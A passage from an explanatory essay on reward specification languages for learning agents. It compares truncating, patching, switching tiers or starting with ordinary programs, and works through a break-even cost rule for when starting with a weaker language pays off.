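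Neither case shows whether starting with a less powerful language was a mistake. Facebook does not estimate what it saved by using FXL in the earlier years, or what it would have spent by starting with Haskell. Such accounts are also a biased sample, because teams whose restricted language remains adequate have no migration to write about.

### Four responses and a break-even rule

A team that expects its tasks to grow can choose between four responses. The table applies them to the two examples.

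| Response | Counting up to ten visits | Retracing ten moves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate: stay in the weak language and set a limit | 22 states | Over a million states | Longer tasks earn no reward |
| Patch: put the missing memory in other code | A counter in the labelling function | A list of moves in the labelling function | Checks on the machine no longer cover the whole rule |
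| Switch: move this specification to a higher tier | One counter | A stack, with a policy that sees the top symbol | New checks, learning software and training |
| Start high: write ordinary programs from the beginning | A few lines of Python | A few lines of Python | No general guarantees, even for tasks that never grow |

Truncation is the obvious choice for the counting task if losing one episode in a thousand is acceptable, but it is not a serious option for retracing long routes. Patching often looks like the least work at the time, but each new task may need another patch, and the earlier "counts match" example shows how a patch can hide an error from every check on the machine.

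For the choice between starting low and starting high, let S be what the team saves by using the weaker language, for example in reviewing and debugging. Let C be the cost of switching later and p the chance that the task outgrows its language. Starting low is worthwhile if the expected cost of switching is less than the saving:

pC < S, or p < S/C

These figures are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured S or C for reward specifications. If the weaker language saves 3 days of work (S) and switching takes 15 (C), the team should start with the weaker language if the chance of outgrowing it is below 3/15, or 20%. If truncation would solve the problem in one day, C is 1 and S/C exceeds 1, so starting with the weaker language is better even if the task is certain to outgrow it.

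This simple version assumes the team keeps the whole saving even if it switches. If the team typically switches halfway through the project and loses half the saving, the condition becomes p < S/(C + S/2). With the same figures, the threshold falls from 20% to about 18%.

The number of specifications matters much more. Suppose a team writes 40 specifications and saves half a day on each by starting low, or 20 days in total. The first switch requires 14 days of work on checks and learning software, which later switches can reuse, and each switch also takes one day of its own. If every specification has the same independent chance p of outgrowing its language, the expected cost in days is

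14(1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰) + 40p

At p = 10%, this comes to about 18 days, so starting low is slightly better. The break-even point is about 15%. A team with only one such specification would save half a day and risk losing 15, so starting low is better only if p is below about 3%.

The calculation for 40 specifications assumes that each can move separately, as a tiered design allows. If one task that outgrows the language forces the team to rewrite all 40, switching takes much more work. Language models can reduce the translation work, but the agents may still need retraining.

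A team can estimate p by counting how many of its past specifications needed a higher limit, a new kind of label or a labelling function with memory. The last is easy to miss because the specification still appears to belong to the lower tier.
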